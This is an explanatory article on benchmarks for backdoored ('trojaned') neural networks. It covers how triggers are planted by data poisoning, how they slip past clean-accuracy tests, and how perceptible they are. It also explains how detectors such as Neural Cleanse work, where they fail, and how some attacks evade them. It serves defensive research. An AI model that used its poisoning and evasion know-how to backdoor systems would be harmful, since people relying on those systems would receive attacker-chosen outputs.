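# Benchmarks for neural trojans with small triggers, and how they differ from tests with visible triggers

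## What a neural trojan is and what can be tested about it

A neural trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The network then gives an output that the attacker picked in advance, but otherwise it works as its user expects. Researchers first planted trojans in image classifiers and have since planted them in language models, malware scanners and game-playing agents, but triggers are still easiest to understand in images.

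To test a defence, researchers build benchmarks by planting trojans themselves, so that they know the right answer, and then measuring whether a method finds or removes them. In one kind of benchmark, software has to do this on its own. The other kind uses triggers such as a fork or a smiley face and tests whether a person can name them from a tool's output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of the second kind in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They wrote that security researchers worry most about triggers that humans cannot perceive and that an earlier benchmark covers those, so they chose perceptible ones. It is not obvious that visibility is the right way to separate the two kinds, since the best-known early trigger, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, was also visible.

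### Planting a trojan by data poisoning

The yellow square comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the usual starting point for the subject, although *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) traces the first demonstrations back to 2013. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who pays a dishonest company to train a network. Acting as that company, they took a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, pasted the square onto stop signs, relabelled those signs as speed limits, and trained a network on the result. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

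The running example here is a slightly simpler trojan from *Neural Cleanse*. Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on 32-by-32-pixel images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and they picked the wrong output at random. If that output is a speed limit, the classifier labels any sign with the square as a speed limit.

The attacker starts with the 35,288 training images, picks some at random, stamps the square into the corner of each and changes its label to "speed limit", whatever the sign really shows. The share of training images that the attacker alters is the poisoning rate. Wang and colleagues used rates between 10% and 20%, which at the lower end means about 3,500 images here. Training then proceeds as usual. It adjusts the network's weights, $\Theta$, to make a total error as small as possible, and that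 total now has two parts:

$$\sum_{(x,z)\,\in\,\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x), z) \;+\; \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(T(x)), t)$$

Here $F_\Theta(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$, $z$ is the correct label, $T(x)$ is the image with the square stamped in, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far an output is from a label. The stamped images show many kinds of signs and have little in common except the square. Weights that make the second sum small therefore respond to the square and let it override the rest of the picture.

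An attacker can insert a trojan without changing the network's design. The user usually specifies the architecture, so instead of adding a second network to detect the trigger and a switch to change the output, the attacker has to fit the trigger detector into the existing weights. Gu and colleagues found evidence of such detectors in a classifier of handwritten digits, where some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

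The target class is the label that the trigger produces, and the source class is the image's true class. The running example is a universal trojan because the square works on every source class. Gu and colleagues' attack on stop signs is class-specific because it has one source class. Making a trojan class-specific takes extra work because the network must also learn to ignore the trigger on images of other classes. For each relabelled image of the source class, Casper and colleagues added the same trigger to an image of another class and kept its correct label.

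Poisoning rates can be far below 10%. Casper and colleagues pasted their patches into one training image in 3,000, so someone who looked at a hundred random training images would have about a 97% chance of seeing no patches.

A trojaned model's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the planted output, and its clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. For the white square, the ASR was 97.40% and clean accuracy was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for the same network trained without the trojan. Mazeika and colleagues computed the ASR over a test set in which every image carries the trigger. If such a set includes images that already belong to the target class, and its ten classes are equally common, a perfect classifier with no trojan would still have an ASR of 10%.

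### Why an ordinary test set misses it

Gu and colleagues consider a user who holds back some labelled images and accepts a network only if its accuracy on them reaches a chosen minimum. Those images don't contain the trigger, so the check measures only clean accuracy, which the attacker has taken care to preserve. Across 90 trojans in the digit classifier, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a trojan, and sometimes 0.05 points lower, so no minimum could separate the trojaned networks from the others.

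Average accuracy can hide a larger drop in the target class. In the traffic-sign experiment, the yellow square lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, it fell to 76.3%. A user might have noticed the drop by comparing the network with a clean copy, but a user who had a clean copy would have little need for the other one. Another approach is to check whether a model's ordinary mistakes lean towards one class, but Wang and colleagues found that this consistently failed on their German traffic-sign model.

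A user could look for a trojan by trying out triggers, but even black-and-white patterns of 4 by 4 pixels give about 55 million candidates, because there are 65,536 patterns and each has 841 possible positions in a 32-by-32 image. Allowing colour or other sizes adds more. In practice the search is easier, because a carelessly trained trojan also responds to patterns that resemble its trigger. *Tracks*, the task page for the competition that Mazeika and colleagues ran, describes a detector that exploits this weakness by applying random triggers and measuring how the outputs shift. The organisers trained their own trojans to respond narrowly to the right pattern.

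### What the defender has to work with

Most of these benchmarks assume roughly the same situation, in which a defender gets a trained model from a party they do not fully trust. The defender has the model's weights, so they can run and inspect it, and a few correctly labelled clean examples. They do not have the training data and have never seen the trigger. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists three ways to end up in this position: using someone else's dataset, paying someone else to run the training, or downloading a finished model. The last is the hardest for the defender, since the attacker may have edited the weights directly without poisoning any data.

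The same assumption guided TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme that began in 2020 and built 19,264 models for testing, about half of them with trojans. The programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often have little or no view of how a supplier trained them, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

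Benchmark entrants usually get more to work with than this. Mazeika and colleagues gave them the networks' full image datasets and 1,000 networks labeled as trojaned or clean to train a detector on. A high score under these conditions is weaker evidence that a detector would work for a buyer who has one suspicious model and nothing similar to compare it with. TrojAI reduced the training material over time, and some later rounds released only one clean and one trojaned model.

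### Five tasks and their scores

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level detection | A model that may contain a trojan | A suspicion score | Area under the ROC curve |
| Trigger reconstruction | A model known to contain a trojan | A guess at the trigger | Overlap with the true trigger |
| Run-time detection | A model in use and each new input | Accept or reject | Triggered inputs caught; clean inputs wrongly rejected |
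| Mitigation | A model, often with some clean data | A repaired model | ASR and clean accuracy afterwards |
| Human rediscovery | Pictures that a tool makes from the model | A person's choice of trigger | Share of people who choose correctly |

In **model-level detection**, the detector gives each model a suspicion score and flags those above a chosen threshold as trojaned. Each threshold gives a share of trojaned models caught and a share of clean models wrongly flagged. Plotting one share against the other across all thresholds produces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

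For example, a detector might give trojaned models A and B scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and clean models C and D scores of 0.6 and 0.1. A scores higher than both clean models, but B scores higher than only D. Three of the four pairs of a trojaned and a clean model are therefore in the right order, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

Only the order of the scores affects the area, so dividing all four by ten would not change it. TrojAI came to prefer the measure for this reason. Its first main score, cross entropy, penalizes confident mistakes severely, and Reese and colleagues report that teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities instead of distinguishing trojaned models from clean ones. However, the area does not supply a threshold, and a buyer with a single model needs one. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 catches A, misses B and wrongly flags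 C.

A trojan is by definition something that somebody planted, but a detector can examine only a model's weights and behaviour, not its history. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two kinds of sign can therefore look much like a trojaned one. Such false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and its organisers tried to make their models as accurate as possible partly to reduce them.

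**Trigger reconstruction.** The model is already known to contain a trojan, and the task is to find the trigger's location and shape. The usual score is intersection over union, the area shared by the guess and the true trigger divided by the total area they cover. If the guess is a 4-by-4 square two pixels to the left of the true one, they share 8 pixels and together cover 24, for a score of one third. Mazeika and colleagues report a best score of 28.4%, in the same competition where the best detector reached an area under the curve of 99.98%. Evidently, a method can detect a trojan without locating its trigger accurately.

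Overlap with the real trigger is a strict standard, and perhaps the wrong one for some purposes. *Neural Cleanse* uses trigger inversion, which means searching by optimisation for an input change that has the same effect as the unknown trigger. Every trigger that Wang and colleagues recovered this way worked on more than 97.5% of images. But in two face-recognition models, the recovered trigger was in a different part of the image from the real one and less than a tenth of its size. It would have scored badly on overlap even though it reliably activated the trojan.

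**Run-time detection.** A defender can also leave the model as it is and screen its inputs. STRIP, which Reese and colleagues describe, blends each incoming image with other images and checks how much the predictions vary. For an ordinary stop sign, the predictions vary widely. If the white square survives the blending, the prediction stays at "speed limit", which reveals the trigger. The defender has an advantage here that is missing from the other tasks, because the attacker has to show the trigger to use it. The drawback is that the filter can also reject clean inputs.

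**Mitigation.** The aim is to reduce a trojan's effect while keeping the model's normal performance, and either number alone would mislead. A "repaired" traffic-sign model that answers "stop" to everything has an ASR of zero and is useless. TrojAI combined the two into a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

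If a repair took the running example's ASR from 97.4% to 10% and its clean accuracy from 96.5% to 94%, fidelity would be about 0.87. Because fidelity is a product, very different repairs can get the same score. Halving the ASR without losing any accuracy gives 0.5, and so does removing the trojan completely while losing half the accuracy, although few users would think the two repairs equally good. The separate figures, which TrojAI's leaderboard also showed, are therefore worth checking.

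In a **human rediscovery** test, a tool produces pictures of whatever pushes the model towards a given output, and people try to work out the trigger from them. Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans and showed each tool's pictures to 100 people, who picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Averaged over the trojans, people chose correctly less than half the time even with the best single tools.

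The task assumes that a person can pick out and describe the trigger, which is possible for a white square but not for a faint scatter of altered pixels. It also starts with more information than model-level detection does, because the tools in this experiment were given the planted target class and searched for features that produce it.

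## What "small" and "visible" mean for a trigger

The white square in the running example is small, because it covers only 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels, but anyone who looks at the sign can see it. A faint picture laid over the whole sign covers every pixel, but people may miss it. "Small" and "visible" are therefore not opposites. A researcher who calls a trigger small might mean that it covers few pixels, that it changes each pixel only a little, or that people overlook it.

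Five properties distinguish these meanings. Area is the share of pixels that the trigger changes, and amplitude is how much it changes them. Perceptibility is how often people notice the trigger, recognisability is how often they can name it, and suspiciousness is how often people who have noticed it take it for tampering. Anyone with the clean and triggered images can calculate area and amplitude, but measuring the other three requires human viewers. These three also carry over most directly to text triggers, which have no pixels.

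### Area and amplitude

Many triggers fit one formula. If $x$ is the clean image, with pixel values from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), the triggered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot d$$

The pattern $d$ is the picture the attacker adds, the mask $m$ sets its opacity at each pixel from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For the white square, $d$ is white and $m$ is 1 in the 16 corner pixels and 0 elsewhere. To lay a faint picture over the whole sign, the attacker could set $m$ to 0.1 everywhere, making each pixel 90% sign and 10% picture.

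Subtracting $x$ from both sides gives the change that the trigger makes:

$$x' - x = m\odot(d - x)$$

How much a trigger changes an image depends on the image as well as the trigger. For example, a white square pasted onto a white part of a sign changes nothing.

**Area** is the share of pixels where $m$ is above zero. In a 32-by-32 image, one pixel is 1/1,024, or 0.1%. A 3-by-3 patch is 9/1,024, or 0.9%, and the 4-by-4 square of the running example is 1.6%. Casper and colleagues used patches of 64 by 64 pixels in images of 224 by 224, which is 4,096/50,176, or 8.2%. They blurred the edges, so the outermost pixels change very little and 8.2% is a slight overstatement. Each of these patches has four times as many pixels as a whole traffic-sign image in the running example. The patches are larger because they have to show a recognisable object, such as a clownfish or a strawberry, which nine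 pixels can't do.

**Amplitude** has two common measures:

$$\text{maximum change} = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \text{Euclidean change} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Here $i$ runs over every value in the image. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 of them, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

Maximum change and Euclidean change can rank the same two triggers in opposite orders. Suppose the clean image is mid-grey, with every value at 0.5. A white 3-by-3 patch changes 27 values by 0.5 each, so its maximum change is 0.5 and its Euclidean change is $0.5\sqrt{27}$, about 2.6. If the attacker instead blends a black-and-white picture over the whole image at 10% opacity, all 3,072 values change by 0.05, so the maximum change is only 0.05 but the Euclidean change is $0.05\sqrt{3072}$, about 2.8. The patch is therefore ten times as large as the blend by maximum change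 but slightly smaller by Euclidean change.

If a patch and a blended picture contrast equally with the image, the blend makes the larger Euclidean change whenever its opacity exceeds the square root of the fraction of the image that the patch covers. For a 3-by-3 patch on a 32-by-32 image, that threshold is 3/32, or about 9%. For one of Casper and colleagues' 64-by-64 patches on a 224-by-224 image, it is 64/224, or about 29%.

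Real triggers behave the same way. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten kinds of trojan attack on several image datasets, including CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. On CIFAR-10, the patch had a larger maximum change than the blend (0.81 versus 0.19) but a smaller Euclidean change (2.84 versus 4.92).

Another drawback of the Euclidean measure is that it depends on image size. When Tajalli and colleagues moved from 32-by-32 to 80-by-80 images, the Euclidean change of the blend rose from 4.9 to 13.8 because the blend covered more pixels. The change for a patch that kept its size in pixels stayed at about 3.0. A Euclidean change of 5 is therefore hard to interpret without the image size.

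The time of measurement also matters, because some attackers use a fainter trigger in the training data than they later use against the finished model. For one patch attack, Tajalli and colleagues found a maximum change of 0.32 in the poisoned training images and 0.91 in the images that activated the trojan. The trigger would therefore have been much harder to spot in the training data than in the model's inputs.

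### Changes that do not fit the formula

A slight warp adds no picture, so there is nothing obvious to use as $d$. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, made a trigger by moving an image's existing content around. For each position $p$ in the new image, they read the value from a nearby position in the old one:

$$x'(p) = x\big(p + M(p)\big)$$

The warping field $M$ specifies how far away to look and in which direction. Nguyen and Tran made it by placing a 4-by-4 grid of control points over the image, giving each point a random shift, scaling the shifts to a chosen average strength, and interpolating smoothly between the points. They then clipped the field to keep it from reaching outside the image and leaving a suspicious blank border, and used the same field for every image. They judged the effect almost invisible when the grid was coarser than 6 by 6 and the strength was below 0.75, and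 they chose a strength of 0.5.

The first formula is informative only when the attacker fixes $m$ and $d$ in advance, or at least varies them in some simple way, such as moving the patch. Without that restriction, any change would fit the formula, including the warp, because one could set $m$ to 1 everywhere and use each changed image as its own $d$.

A sepia filter has the same problem, because it computes each new colour from the old one. Casper and colleagues made another kind of trigger with this problem by redrawing a whole photograph in the style of wood grain or elephant skin.

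Pixel distances can also be large when an image has moved in a way people barely notice. If a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes to the opposite color, so the maximum change is 1 and the Euclidean change is about 55, the largest possible in a 32-by-32 image. The two checkerboards still look the same to a person. Ordinary photographs are less extreme, but *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people can hardly tell when someone has slightly rotated or shifted one, although the pixel distance may be large. Warps don't always produce large distances, however. The one that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 had a modest maximum change of 0.17 and a Euclidean change of 1.42.

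Area and amplitude are harder to apply when the trigger is an object already in the photograph. For one of their trojans, Casper and colleagues took photographs that already contained a fork and changed only the labels. The triggered image is the original image, so $x' = x$ and both area and amplitude are zero. By these measures, the fork is the smallest possible trigger, even if it fills half the picture. Counting the pixels the fork occupies is a sensible alternative, but that differs from the share of pixels an attacker changed.

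### Why pixel measures cannot stand in for viewers

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm, the family of measures that includes the maximum and Euclidean change, matched what people saw. Neither did structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark, or a distance based on a neural network's internal responses. Many researchers have in effect assumed that perceptibility can be calculated from the image, mostly in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network with no trojan in it. The same work surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 relied on pixel norms. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth did so on the unsupported assumption that the norms match human perception.

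Perceptibility seems to be fairly stable across viewers, but it isn't the same as any of the pixel norms. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an experiment in which 20 students and researchers looked at an image with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest to it. Their choices were largely consistent with each other but differed from the ranking given by the sum of the pixel changes.

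The evidence is more encouraging for LPIPS, which also compares a network's internal responses to two images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how easily people noticed a change, across alterations that included small warps and recolourings. This seems to conflict with the 2019 result on network-based distances. The discrepancy may partly be because a measure can correlate with the average viewer's judgement without being accurate enough to certify that a particular change is unnoticeable.

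LPIPS may also be less reliable for triggers because the alterations in the LPIPS study did not include patches. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found almost identical LPIPS values for a patch (0.0044) and a warp (0.0043). But in a separate experiment by Nguyen and Tran, viewers spotted patches much more easily than warps. The comparison is rough because the images and settings differed, but it is a reason not to replace viewers with LPIPS when a benchmark mixes patches with changes to the whole image.

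### What viewers notice

A useful definition of perceptibility has to allow for people who see triggers everywhere. Someone who calls every image suspicious will catch every trigger. One simple correction is to subtract false alarms:

$$\text{perceptibility} = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{triggered}) - P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{clean})$$

Guessing gives zero on average, and a perfect observer gets 1.

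Nguyen and Tran tested 40 people this way. They briefed the viewers on the attacks, then asked them to judge whether each image was genuine. The table shows the share of triggered images that viewers caught and the share of clean images that they wrongly flagged, both calculated from the published error rates.

| Trigger | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Perceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
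| Patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 0.85 |
| Blended picture | 98.6% | 10.1% | 0.89 |
| Wavy stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% | 0.95 |
| Fake reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% | 0.85 |
| Slight warp | 61.4% | 17.4% | 0.44 |

The warp was clearly the hardest trigger to spot, but "hard to notice" is a fairer description than "imperceptible", the word used in the paper's full title. Viewers who knew what to look for caught three in five warped images while flagging fewer than one in five clean ones.

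The blended picture did worse than the patch, although attackers turned to blending to make poisoned images look more like clean ones. Papers disagree on whether blended triggers are visible. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists them as not visible, while the 2022 survey by Wang and colleagues lists them as visible. Either could be right, depending on the opacity. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) avoids the problem by sorting triggers by how attackers make them, into patches, blends, input transformations, and naturally occurring features such as clothing or accessories.

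A trigger's strength can greatly affect how many people notice it. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) tested triggers in recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. Each of 25 people with some background in deep learning tried to pick the one altered image out of four. For one type of trigger, 4% of them (one person) succeeded at the lowest strength and 96% at ten times that strength. The 4% is oddly low, since guessing would give 25%, and perhaps something in a clean image attracted people's votes. The rise is still far too large to be due to chance. For other triggers in the study, the number of people who noticed also depended on location and colour, which a trigger's area does not reflect.

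Some triggers seem to be imperceptible even to people who are looking for them. In an experiment in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 viewers who had been told what triggers usually look like tried to find the poisoned image in groups of five. The experiment used 200 groups from each dataset, and the viewers did no better than chance, which is one in five.

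Each of these trigger experiments had between 20 and 40 viewers, most of whom knew that something was wrong with some of the images. The results are better evidence about which triggers are easier to see than about how many ordinary users would notice one. A user who isn't expecting a trigger would presumably miss more of them.

### Noticing a trigger without suspecting it

Nguyen and Tran's question, whether an image is genuine, does not show whether viewers noticed the trigger. A viewer might call a patched image genuine because they missed the patch, or because they saw it and took it for a sticker. The difference matters to an attacker, who does not need to hide a trigger that people will see and ignore.

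Wang, Chen and colleagues built their attack on the idea that a visible change may not arouse suspicion if it suits the scene, because people who see a poisoned image normally don't have the clean original beside it. Their example is a red flower in a photograph of a dog. Visible triggers also have a practical advantage, because blurring, compressing, or printing and rephotographing an image can destroy a faint pattern. Not every faint trigger is this fragile, though. When Nguyen and Tran photographed warped images on a screen, the trojan still worked almost every time.

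*Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a small study of whether people notice a pattern in an image and whether they find it suspicious. It showed 20 volunteers 50 images, each overlaid with a semi-transparent pattern. No one had planted a trojan that responded to these patterns, but that doesn't affect how they look. The volunteers named the object in each image and said whether the image looked normal, looked abnormal or had no visible pattern. More than 95% named the object correctly. About 86% noticed the pattern, yet around 60% still considered the images normal and attributed the pattern to a watermark or poor image quality, such as a reflection. It is unclear whether the 60% is a share of all the volunteers or only of those who noticed the pattern, but either way no more than about 40% of the volunteers found the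 images suspicious.

In Nguyen and Tran's test, by contrast, viewers caught nearly 98% of the images with fake reflections. The 2022 survey had called reflections stealthy because people expect to see them in photographs. Part of the gap may come from the two groups looking at different patterns. Briefing probably contributed too, since someone who has just learned that attackers use reflections will not dismiss one as accidental. How suspicious a trigger looks seems to depend at least as much on the viewer's expectations as on the trigger itself.

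A trigger can also be visible without being recognisable. A patch of randomly coloured pixels is easy to notice and may well arouse suspicion, but a viewer could not say what it is. Even a trigger that anyone could name in a photograph, such as a strawberry, is much harder to recognise in the distorted pictures shown in a human rediscovery test.

### Six hard cases

A single pixel is the smallest area of an image that can be changed, and experiments with the TrojanZoo benchmark found that one white pixel can be enough for a working trojan. That pixel's value may still change as much as any pixel in a larger patch. Whether a person notices it depends on the background and how far they enlarge the image. A white dot on a dark sign stands out at ten times actual size but may disappear at actual size, so any claim that a trigger is "imperceptible" should state the viewing size.

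A trigger can be a picture blended over the entire image. People can see and identify the picture at high opacity but can do neither at low opacity, so you can't tell whether a trigger is visible from the word "blend" alone.

A slight warp adds no object that a viewer could name. Someone who notices it can say only that the edges look a little bent, which a lens could equally have caused.

A sepia filter is large by every pixel measure. Nobody would overlook it, and people can name it at once. It would hardly seem suspicious on a holiday picture, because people have seen thousands of filtered photographs, but it would seem suspicious on the live feed from a car's camera.

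One type of trigger that TrojAI used is a coloured polygon on a road sign. It is visible and easy to describe by colour and shape, but it might pass for a sticker, as a real Post-it note would. Its relative size depends on whether it is compared with the whole image or just the sign. A 36-pixel polygon covers 3.5% of a 32-by-32 image, but 14% of a sign that fills a quarter of that image.

Researchers usually test whether a trigger is perceptible by asking viewers to separate altered images from genuine ones. These tests have a gap when the trigger is an object that happened to be in the scene, such as a fork on a table. Nobody altered the images, so viewers will do no better than chance and the fork will count as imperceptible, even though anyone asked what is on the table will mention it.

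The table compares the six cases in a 32-by-32 image. The amplitudes for the blend, warp and filter are Tajalli and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, with their style filter used in place of sepia. The amplitudes for the pixel and the polygon assume a mid-grey background and a pure red polygon. The last three columns are judgements except where they give a test result.

| Trigger | Area | Amplitude (maximum; Euclidean) | Do people notice it? | Can they name it? | Is it suspicious once noticed? |
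|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single white pixel | 0.1% | 0.5; 0.9 | Depends on background and enlargement | Only as a white dot | Rarely; looks like glare or a camera fault |
| Faint blended picture | 100% | 0.19; 4.9 | Depends on opacity; briefed viewers caught 98.6% in Nguyen and Tran's test | Depends on opacity | Sometimes; can pass for a watermark |
| Slight warp | Nearly 100% | 0.17; 1.4 | Often not; briefed viewers caught 61.4% in the same test | No | Rarely; looks like lens distortion |
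| Sepia filter | 100% | 0.49; 10.8 | Yes | Yes | Rarely on a snapshot, probably on a live camera feed |
| Coloured polygon on a road sign | 3.5% | 0.5; 5.2 | Yes | Yes, by colour and shape | Possibly; can pass for a sticker |
| Fork on the table | 0% changed | 0; 0 | They see the fork, but there is no alteration to notice | Yes | No |

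## How detection methods use the assumption that triggers are small

A search for a trigger nearly always finds a change that works, even in a clean model. With no limit on how much it can change an image, an optimiser can make any classifier label every picture as a speed limit, for example by painting a speed-limit sign over it. A defender who uses trigger inversion therefore needs a way to tell a planted trigger from a change that would fool any model. Neural Cleanse, the method that Wang and colleagues tried on the white square, does this by size, flagging a model when an unusually small change is enough to produce one of its classes.

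### The search in Neural Cleanse

The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so they run one search for each class, which means 43 searches for the traffic-sign classifier. Each search starts with clean images and looks for a single mask $m$ and pattern $d$ that turn nearly all of them into class $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,d}\;\sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot d),\,t\big)\;+\;\lambda\,|m|$$

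The first term is small when the model labels the altered images as $t$. In the second term, $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. The network's weights stay fixed. Because mask values can be fractions, their sum changes smoothly and the search can follow its gradient. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ as the search runs, so that the trigger it finds still makes the model label more than 99% of the clean images as $t$.

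The sum $|m|$ combines area with opacity. A solid 4-by-4 square has a mask size of 16. A picture blended over a whole 32-by-32 image at 10% opacity has a mask size of 102, about the same as a solid square 10 pixels wide. The sum doesn't include the pattern's colours, so a trigger that barely differs from its background can have the same mask size as one that stands out.

The argument for using size has two steps. Let $\delta_i$ be the smallest mask that turns nearly every image into class $i$, and let $|T|$ be the mask size of a real trigger for class $t$. Then

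$$\delta_t \;\le\; |T| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\delta_i$$

The left-hand inequality follows almost from logic alone, because the attacker's own trigger already works, so the smallest mask that works cannot be larger. In the sign classifier, the recovered mask had a size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the real square. In a face-recognition model with a 24-by-24 square, the mask's size was 171, compared with 576 for the square.

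The right-hand inequality holds only if attackers choose a trigger much smaller than any change that would make the network output an untouched class. Wang and colleagues assume they will, because attackers want to avoid detection, but the way a network learns a trojan does not require a small trigger.

### A ten-class example

Suppose the searches on a ten-class model return masks of size 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 12. To decide whether 12 is unusually small, Neural Cleanse first takes the median of the ten sizes, which is 97.5. It then takes each size's distance from that median. These distances run from 2.5 to 85.5, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 12.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the last class is

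$$\frac{|12-97.5|}{1.4826\times 12.5}=\frac{85.5}{18.5}\approx 4.6$$

Wang and colleagues flag any class with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median, so they would flag this class as the target. Medians work well here because a few extreme values hardly change them. With the mean and standard deviation, the same class would score only 2.7, because its small mask lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

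If the trojaned class had a mask size of 75 instead of 12, the median and the median absolute deviation would stay the same, and its index would fall to 22.5/18.5, or about 1.2. The clean class with a mask size of 120 has the same index, so the test would miss the trojan, even though the trojan might work as reliably as before. The mask sizes of the nine clean classes put the cutoff in this example at about 60.

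The test also needs enough classes, because it compares them with each other. In a model with two classes, both masks are equally far from the median, so each has an index of 0.67 whatever their sizes. Neural Cleanse could never flag such a model without a different rule for what counts as a small mask.

The test worked well on the models that Wang and colleagues built or borrowed. All six trojaned models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. Six models is a small sample, however, and the test also flagged some classes that were not targets. In a trojaned face-recognition model with 1,283 people, it flagged the true target and 23 others. Chance might explain many of these, since about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 people, would fall below the cutoff under a normal distribution, but chance alone would not explain why the clean version of the same model had no class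 below it.

### How large a trigger can be

Wang and colleagues tested the size assumption by enlarging the white square on the sign classifier from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. Neural Cleanse detected the trojan for squares up to 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. For larger squares, the recovered mask was about as large as the masks for the clean classes. The limit was 18% of the image for a classifier of handwritten digits and 39% for the model with 1,283 faces.

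Neural Cleanse compares a trigger's size with the change needed to turn every input into some other class, regardless of how visible the trigger is. It detects a conspicuous white square that covers a fifth of a road sign, because turning every sign into some other class takes an even larger change. Wang and colleagues attribute the different size limits to the number of classes, since a model that distinguishes more classes should need a larger change to send every input to one of them. Their evidence is thin, because going from 10 digits to 43 signs hardly moved the limit, and the face images differ from the others in more than the number of classes.

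Researchers who assume that triggers are small argue that if an attacker uses a larger one, people will see it more easily. They acknowledge that someone might find a way to enlarge a trigger without making it more obvious, and slight image warps already do this.

Other changes to the trigger mattered less. Neural Cleanse detected squares of randomly coloured pixels in all four models where Wang and colleagues planted them, and it also detected triangles and checkerboards in the sign classifier. But once more than 8 of the 43 sign classes had their own triggers, small masks were no longer unusual and the outlier test became less effective. The recovered masks were still smaller than those of the clean classes, so the search had worked and a person looking at the results could have spotted the trojans.

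The standard search also misses class-specific trojans, because it looks for a change that works on images of every class. Searching each pair of source and target classes separately can find them, but the sign classifier then needs 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues tested this method on one trojan in the digit classifier, and it worked.

### Later searches that assume more

Several teams in TrojAI kept the search for a mask and pattern and added further assumptions about the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, which works on one class at a time and prioritises classes whose masks are already small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class in full. TopoTrigger penalises masks that fall into many separate pieces, on the assumption that a real trigger is one compact patch. It also generates several candidates,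 because the first one found may not be the attacker's.

ODSCAN applies the assumption that triggers are small most strictly. It scans object detectors, which draw boxes around things in a picture and label each box. It searches only for polygon triggers, whose shape it can adjust, and so rules out triggers spread over the whole image. The reasoning is that object detectors mostly process physical scenes, where an attacker can stick a patch on something but can hardly recolour the entire view. The restriction also helps detect trojans that respond only to one exact pattern, which a looser search tends to miss. Across 594 models from two TrojAI rounds, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

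That result shows how much detection improves when the type of trigger is known in advance. It is weaker evidence of how well the detector would work on a model from an unknown supplier, because a trigger in that model might not be a polygon.

Small patches can also be hard to find. The same report describes GRASP, an attack that alters how quickly a model's output changes around triggered images. This removes the gradients that the search follows, without requiring a larger trigger.

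### Searching among features

Neural Cleanse also assumes that one mask and one pattern can reproduce the trigger on every image. Warps and sepia filters do not meet this condition, but a faint blended picture does. Its mask size is 102, smaller than the 196 of a 14-by-14 square, so Neural Cleanse may well be able to detect it.

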